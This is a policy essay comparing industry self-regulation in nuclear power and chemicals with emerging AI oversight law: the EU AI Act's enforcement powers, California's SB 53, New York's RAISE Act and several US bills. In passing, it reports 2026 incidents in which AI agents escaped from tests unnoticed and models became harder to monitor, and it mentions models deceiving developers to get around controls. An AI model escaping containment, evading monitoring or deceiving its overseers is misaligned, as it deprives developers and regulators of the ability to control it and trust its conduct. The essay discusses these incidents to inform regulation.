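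At its usual pace, INPO would have inspected Davis-Besse at least once after the first signs of corrosion. Because its reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether the inspectors missed those signs or saw them and failed to get anything done. The other utilities had a strong reason to want the leak found, since an accident at one plant would hurt them all, but that shared interest did not lead to its discovery. FirstEnergy cared more about the chance to delay an expensive shutdown than about the grade it might get from its peers.

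INPO calls the episode a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to have its managers study the case and to investigate any abnormal condition they could not readily explain. Its teams then checked at each plant whether it had done so. This used the network well, because a lesson from one plant reached all of them.

The partnership between INPO and the regulator is changing. Camacho reported in April 2026 that the NRC planned to cut back its inspections, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Some start-ups designing new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join INPO, and only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to its scheme for reactor suppliers. TerraPower has since become the first advanced reactor company to join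 INPO (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

Some of the start-ups' reluctance to join INPO is reasonable, because INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors and many of them have not built anything yet. But the start-ups did not live through Three Mile Island, and INPO cannot compel them to join. If the NRC relies more on INPO while they stay outside it, the least experienced operators could receive less scrutiny than established ones.

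### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it soon afterwards. To be members, companies had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter published by the National Academies that trade associations adopt such codes in industries that the public thinks are unsafe or cannot be trusted to control themselves.

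The chemical companies had the same motive to regulate themselves as the nuclear utilities. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers. But a company can save money by leaving the work to others. The American association could expel a member that broke the codes, but it had no inspectors like INPO's to find out which members had broken them.

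King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members among about 1,500 chemical companies in the decade to 1996. The whole industry was becoming cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But members were improving more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

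Companies chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If companies with the hardest problems were keenest to improve their image, members could look worse even if the programme was helping them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, it uses factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected a particular plant's pollution.

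They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so membership set a plant back by between three and four years. The estimate assumes that the chosen factors affected pollution only through membership, which nobody can fully prove. Still, two studies using different methods found no benefit, and both suggest harm.

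Membership may have given companies a good name whatever they did, so a company that would otherwise have cleaned up to placate its neighbours could point to the Responsible Care logo instead. This could explain why a promise to pollute less led to more pollution, and it would mean that a weak scheme can be worse than none. The same could happen in AI if customers and politicians take a company's signature on a safety accord as evidence that its models are safe.

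The programme may have done better with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in a separate study that membership reduced them. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put annual accident losses in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. It makes sense that companies would keep the promises that save them money, as utilities did with emergency shutdowns.

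These studies cover the programme before its biggest reform. Since 2005 every American member has had to get certification from an independent body, so the 16 percent estimate is evidence against unchecked promises, and it would be unfair to apply it to the certified programme. Andrew King's work with Lenox contributed to the reform. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes King's view that successful programmes more often use third parties to check compliance, and that they discipline members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification does not guarantee lower emissions, because a certifier may confirm that a company has a sound management system without measuring its emissions. If the company also chooses and pays the certifier, the problems seen with Gujarat's pollution auditors could recur.

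### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) offers a theory that fits both industries fairly well. It describes a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

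Each part of the pyramid depends on the others. Punishing every fault makes honest companies resentful and secretive, but persuasion alone gets nothing from a company that has decided not to listen. A regulator whose only other option is to close the company will seldom dare to do so, and the company knows this. Intermediate penalties make the threat believable, so the regulator rarely has to carry it out. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a cooperative regulator would become too friendly with the industry, so they wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in its negotiations.

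Peach Bottom had something like the whole pyramid, with INPO's letters at the base and the NRC's shutdown order near the top. Responsible Care had little above the base. Government agencies enforced pollution laws at chemical plants, but not the association's codes, which went further than the law. INPO's secrecy clearly departs from the theory, because no public interest group can see its reports.

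*Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides a more direct test, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. It examines when companies that had promised to police themselves improved. Companies were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, which supports the idea that persuasion needs an enforcer in the background. But they were less likely to keep their promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment.

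The second result complicates the theory but does not refute it. Companies that promise under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, while those that promise freely may have managers who mean it. The pyramid also starts with persuasion, so a regulator that opens with threats is misusing it. However, companies were not assigned to these conditions at random, and regulators may have threatened those least likely to improve anyway.

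Short and Toffel also found that companies with a poor record of obeying the law, which most need to change, were much less likely to follow through on their promises to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

For AI, this suggests that steady surveillance would do more good than sudden threats. The American government had done the opposite before the six companies signed their accord. It had used export controls against Anthropic in June and had no inspectors regularly checking any developer's safety controls.

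### Would one AI accident hurt every company?

The first argument for an AI version of INPO is that one company's accident can harm the whole industry. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power, although no American or German company had caused it. A disaster involving one company's AI model could easily bring restrictions on every developer. In 2026 the break-ins by AI models during tests led to demands on the whole industry, including companies that had not disclosed any. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than there were nuclear utilities, so each would bear a larger share of the damage and have less reason to leave the policing to others.

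*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper that draws on nuclear power and aviation, argues that voluntary schemes can use developers' own expertise and resources to deal with new risks. This is an advantage because government testers are short of both.

But nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, at least in INPO's early years, so one utility's trouble did not bring another new customers. AI developers compete directly. Suppose an accident at one company would cost each rival $1 billion through stricter rules but bring each $1.2 billion of that company's business. Each rival would be $200 million better off and would have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. This probably describes small accidents better than large ones, because a catastrophe could shrink the whole market. An industry that polices itself out of shared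 fear may therefore work to prevent catastrophes but neglect the smaller failures that could warn of them.

Rivals may also be unwilling to let each other inspect their operations. The Oil Spill Commission expected this to be harder for oil companies than for utilities, because their technology varied more and they feared revealing secrets or breaking antitrust law. All of these obstacles apply to AI companies. An engineer on loan from Google could learn a lot about how OpenAI trains its models during a two-week inspection. A permanent staff with strict confidentiality rules would reduce this risk, but it would lose some of the up-to-date knowledge that INPO gets from borrowed employees.

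AI companies will sometimes expose one another's failings, as Amazon's chief executive did when he reported the flaw in Anthropic's Fable model to the treasury secretary. The chief executives of INPO's member utilities do this too, but in private meetings where the usual response is an offer of help. A developer that expects its rivals to take what they learn to the White House will tell them as little as it can. Someone who values public safety above industry harmony might still prefer Amazon's approach, because a private warning would have left the government uninformed. INPO's rule on reporting to the NRC is a reasonable compromise because it lets a utility report its own violation first.

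AI has no regulator like the NRC to receive such a report or to give peers' criticism the force it had at Peach Bottom. The US government can use export controls to force a model off the market, but developers don't need its permission to launch one.

In these respects AI in late 2026 looks more like the chemical industry before 2005 than like nuclear power. The companies have promised to agree on standards, and they will hire their own auditors. For something closer to INPO, they could pay for a common inspectorate with its own expert staff and have it read out every company's grade in front of all the chief executives. The Oil Spill Commission insisted that such a body be separate from the industry's lobbyists, and AI companies would be sensible to accept the same condition.

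Even a good inspectorate would cover only its members. Nobody can run an American power reactor without a licence, so INPO can identify every potential member, and for decades every operator has joined. But anyone with enough computing power can train an AI model, and Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can download. An accident with one of those models could bring new restrictions on all six companies in the American accord, even though they had no way to inspect the model before its release.

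## Laws that put powers behind review

A law can bind companies that would not join a voluntary scheme. The European Union has had such a law for the most capable AI models since 2025, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer or take its model off the European market. California requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

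### How Europe wrote its code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these developers must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from cyberattack, and evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Act describes these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 supplies the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

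The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, who chaired the working groups. They took comments on three drafts from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. They said other participants could do little in the large meetings except submit written questions and vote for each other's questions.

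A month earlier, the chairs had moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a list of optional ones, which suited the developers. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this suggests capture but does not prove it, because nobody has shown that the workshops caused the change. The chairs also had a respectable reason for the change, since other parts of the Act deal with discrimination.

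The chairs kept at least one demanding rule. Companies that sign the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes outside testing as an obligation under the Act. The Act requires testing but does not say an outsider must do it, so this duty comes mainly from the Code. The rule is a fairly good result for a co-designed standard, and it probably helped that the companies could comment on the text but did not write it.

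### Signing and refusing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

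Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies, while one that has not signed must persuade the Commission's AI Office in some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The main benefit of signing is therefore simpler dealings with the regulator. By contrast, a chemical company that disliked the Responsible Care code could leave the association and no longer have any duty under the code.

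The Code still depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. The outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem, because the developers choose them, as factories in Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors.

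### What the AI Office may do

The Act gave developers a year to comply before the Commission could enforce these duties. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but not the powers over model developers, which took effect on 2 August.

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. If that fails, the office can demand documents and information. It can then require access to the model and evaluate it, with or without outside experts. It can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

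This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, with persuasion at the base and removal from the market at the top. It is not a licensing system, because a developer can release a model in Europe without the AI Office's permission, and the office has to find a reason to act after release.

An invented case gives a sense of how strong the threat of a fine is. Suppose that a company has a turnover of €20 billion and could comply only by delaying a model at a cost of €50 million. The maximum fine is

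0.03 × €20,000m = €600m.

If the company cares only about the fine, it delays when the chance of paying the maximum is above 50/600, or about 8 percent. That threshold is low, but a regulator can have the power to impose large fines for years and never collect one, as apparently happened with the FDA and trial registration.

Whether companies take the chance seriously depends partly on the office's staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising these models alone. The office also had the right to test models before it was fully equipped to do so. In September the Commission was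 still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined, so the office can get answers from unwilling developers, which UK AISI and the American centre cannot do.

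The companies replied, but Virkkunen told reporters in November that the Commission still had no overall picture, even though developers had been reporting incidents in which their AI agents escaped from tests. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents had done. A legal duty to report is not much use when the company has not noticed the incident. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

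According to Uuk, the office also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. UK AISI had published evidence of this about GPT-6 Astra in September. The two kinds of body could work together in this way, with a reviewer that has no powers publishing a problem and a regulator elsewhere demanding an explanation, although nobody has said that the British finding prompted the office's question.

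By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They expected the proceedings to begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record yet of a fine, an ordered change or a compulsory evaluation under these powers.

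The case could depend on where the break-ins happened. The Act exempts some research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argued that the exemption applies, the strongest AI review law in force would not cover some of the most serious accidents of 2026. American drug law had a similar gap when Merrell distributed thalidomide as an experimental drug.

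American politics may also affect the Commission's decisions. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because the first few months would set expectations for years. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would show that the Commission will use those powers, but it might also start a trade dispute that costs Europe far more than the fine raises.

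### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California became the first American state to pass a law specifically on advanced AI, as Lawfare notes. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

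The law sets no standard for how good the framework must be. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. A company breaks the law if it falls short of its own promises, so it can comply by promising little and doing it. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague, although anyone can read and compare the frameworks.

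Before releasing a model, a developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators "(if any)", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). So the law does not require independent testing. Large developers must send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is useful because a review tied to public release would miss those models. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

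The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company would not accept a delay that cost it $50 million to avoid a $1 million fine. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, because it gives the attorney general a much firmer basis for a case than the Federal Trade Commission would have if a company broke the White House accord.

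Companies must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition is narrow. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 2026 break-ins made news around the world but are not known to have injured anyone. Some might still qualify as cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a break-in to the state.

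*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. It presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may let people get hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can use later.

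That is a reasonable defence of a modest first law, but so far California has done more to require disclosure than to check it. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs stronger means of evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It will also need people who can judge what it receives, and such people are scarce. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the office that receives California's incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

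### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, much sooner than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

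The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Like California, New York does not require independent testing of models.

Illinois also has a law on frontier safety, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by California's.

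### A legal footing for the testing centre

The American testing centre exists because successive administrations have chosen to keep it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would establish it by statute. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

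The bill would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations at his or her discretion. That might have made it more awkward for officials to silence the centre in June 2026. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill would not require publication. Testing would remain voluntary, the director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, and the arrangement would end after five years.

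The bill would make the centre more secure by giving it a legal footing, but it could also weaken the centre's findings. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the centre to regulate the company's related activities. The clause is meant to encourage companies to be open, and it might. But a reviewer without powers often relies on another authority to act on what it finds. Depending on how courts read the clause, the centre could learn of a dangerous flaw from a company's own documents and regulators could be unable to use them.

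### Licensed verifiers

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The testing centre would license private "independent verification organisations", and every large developer would have to hire one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the verifiers would judge both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. They would report to the centre and could refer violations to the attorney general. Companies that broke the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. The centre's budget would rise to $100 million a year.

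As Transformer points out, the draft would not force a company to follow its verifier's recommendations. It would also make verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity might attract more firms to a risky new business, but it would give verifiers one less reason to be careful.

The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills. Its safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. The bill improves on the draft in some ways. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were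 independent of the AI industry.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate repair, and been ignored. A critical report would therefore protect the verifier. For the invented auditor described earlier, honesty cost $3 million on average and exposure of a false report cost $20 million, so honesty paid only if the chance of exposure was above 15 percent. If exposure also cost the auditor its licence, bringing the total loss to $60 million, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

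However, the bill counts a model as "safe enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could put reliable probabilities on the worst harms from AI, yet a private verifier would have to weigh those harms against the benefits of a general-purpose product. The verifier could defend almost any answer, which would make the threat of losing its licence less credible.

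The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. The secretary did something similar in June 2026 by stretching export law. If a law granted this power explicitly, companies would at least know what officials have to show before using it.

### Mandatory evaluation, and the new Congress

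Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. A company that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

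Even this bill would not immediately create an FDA for AI. Developers would have to participate before releasing a model, but they would not need a good result. The department would use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. That order makes some sense, since officials would see several models tested before deciding which tests a model must pass. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants mandatory government review and has said that outside audits alone are not enough.

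The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but they do not take control until January, when every unfinished bill lapses. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would require more incident reporting, as well as audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

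The new majorities hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each house, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. A law with real powers would therefore need Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

### Would mandatory review go out of date?

Critics worry that a law will lock in today's tests and that companies will learn to pass them while new dangers go unexamined. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that Congress can avoid this by licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute. Verifiers would have to update their methods or lose their licences. Europe similarly keeps the detail in a Code that experts can revise.

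This answers the objection about tests but not the one about which models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would review that number every two years, but they could only raise it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model and sold almost nothing would not need an audit.

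### Would companies say less?

A company that fears a fine may tell a reviewer only what the law requires. There is a little evidence from Europe on whether this happens. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August 2026, and the office says its informal dialogues will continue. Since then, developers have answered its requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with UK AISI despite being subject to European fines. But only four months have passed, and outsiders cannot see whether the companies now volunteer less.

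The AI Security and Innovation Act addresses this fear by barring regulators from using what companies share. That probably goes too far. Congress could instead protect the information a company volunteers while letting regulators use their own powers to demand the same facts. Reporting a flaw early would then leave a company no worse off than hiding it.

### Who could afford it?

amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that licensed verifiers could become a bottleneck. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, a new developer may run out of money while it waits, and the shortage would work like a ban. The essay cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, which is what Stigler would have expected of a leading company that can easily pay for compliance.

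The bill's sponsors reply that small companies would be exempt, and the same essay acknowledges that only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier. Congress's audit office would also examine the market for verifiers every year. So the bill is unlikely to seriously harm a start-up. The risk is greater for a growing rival that has just crossed the $5 billion threshold, because it would have to wait behind companies whose verifiers already knew their systems. A public body that did the tests itself, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, would avoid delays caused by a shortage of private verifiers, but could easily cause delays of its own if Congress gave it too few staff.

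### Could the government abuse the power?

The best support for this fear comes from June 2026, when officials withdrew Anthropic's models without publishing their evidence. They also acted without any law on AI review, which is a reason to pass one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would at least be open to administrative review and, within limits, to challenge in court. Those limits matter because a company that wins after three months may have lost most of what its model would have earned.

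The fight over state laws has done more to hold the bills back. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years, including the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. One advocacy group called this "a generational mistake", Cybersecurity Dive reports, while some Republicans thought the draft's own rules would harm innovation. Developers can fairly complain about following several sets of rules for one model. But if Congress removed the state laws and then failed to fund or staff the federal system, the public would have less protection than before. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which largely removes that risk.

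### What each law or bill adds

These laws and bills add powers in roughly the same order. The lightest require a company to describe its precautions and report accidents. Stronger ones add an outsider to check, then a public body that can demand access to the model, and finally an official who can stop it.

| Law or bill | What a developer must disclose | Who must check | What officials can do about a model |
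|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (bill) | Nothing | Nobody; the centre tests by agreement | Nothing |
| SB 53, California | Framework, risk reports, incidents | Nobody independent | Nothing directly; they can penalise the developer |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Framework, risk reports, incidents | Nobody independent | Nothing directly; they can penalise the developer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Framework, risk reports, incidents | A licensed verifier | Seek a court order against violations |
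| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Framework, risk reports, incidents | An outside auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Suspend or limit it in an emergency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Whatever the Energy Department requests | The Energy Department | Penalise release without evaluation |
| AI Act, European Union | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Outside evaluators, for most models under the Code; the AI Office may test too | Order changes, restrict it or recall it |

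Of these measures, the AI Act is the only one already in force that lets officials insist on testing a model or remove it from sale, but it lets a company release the model first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the only one that would require a government evaluation before every release it covers, but a company whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress later decided otherwise.
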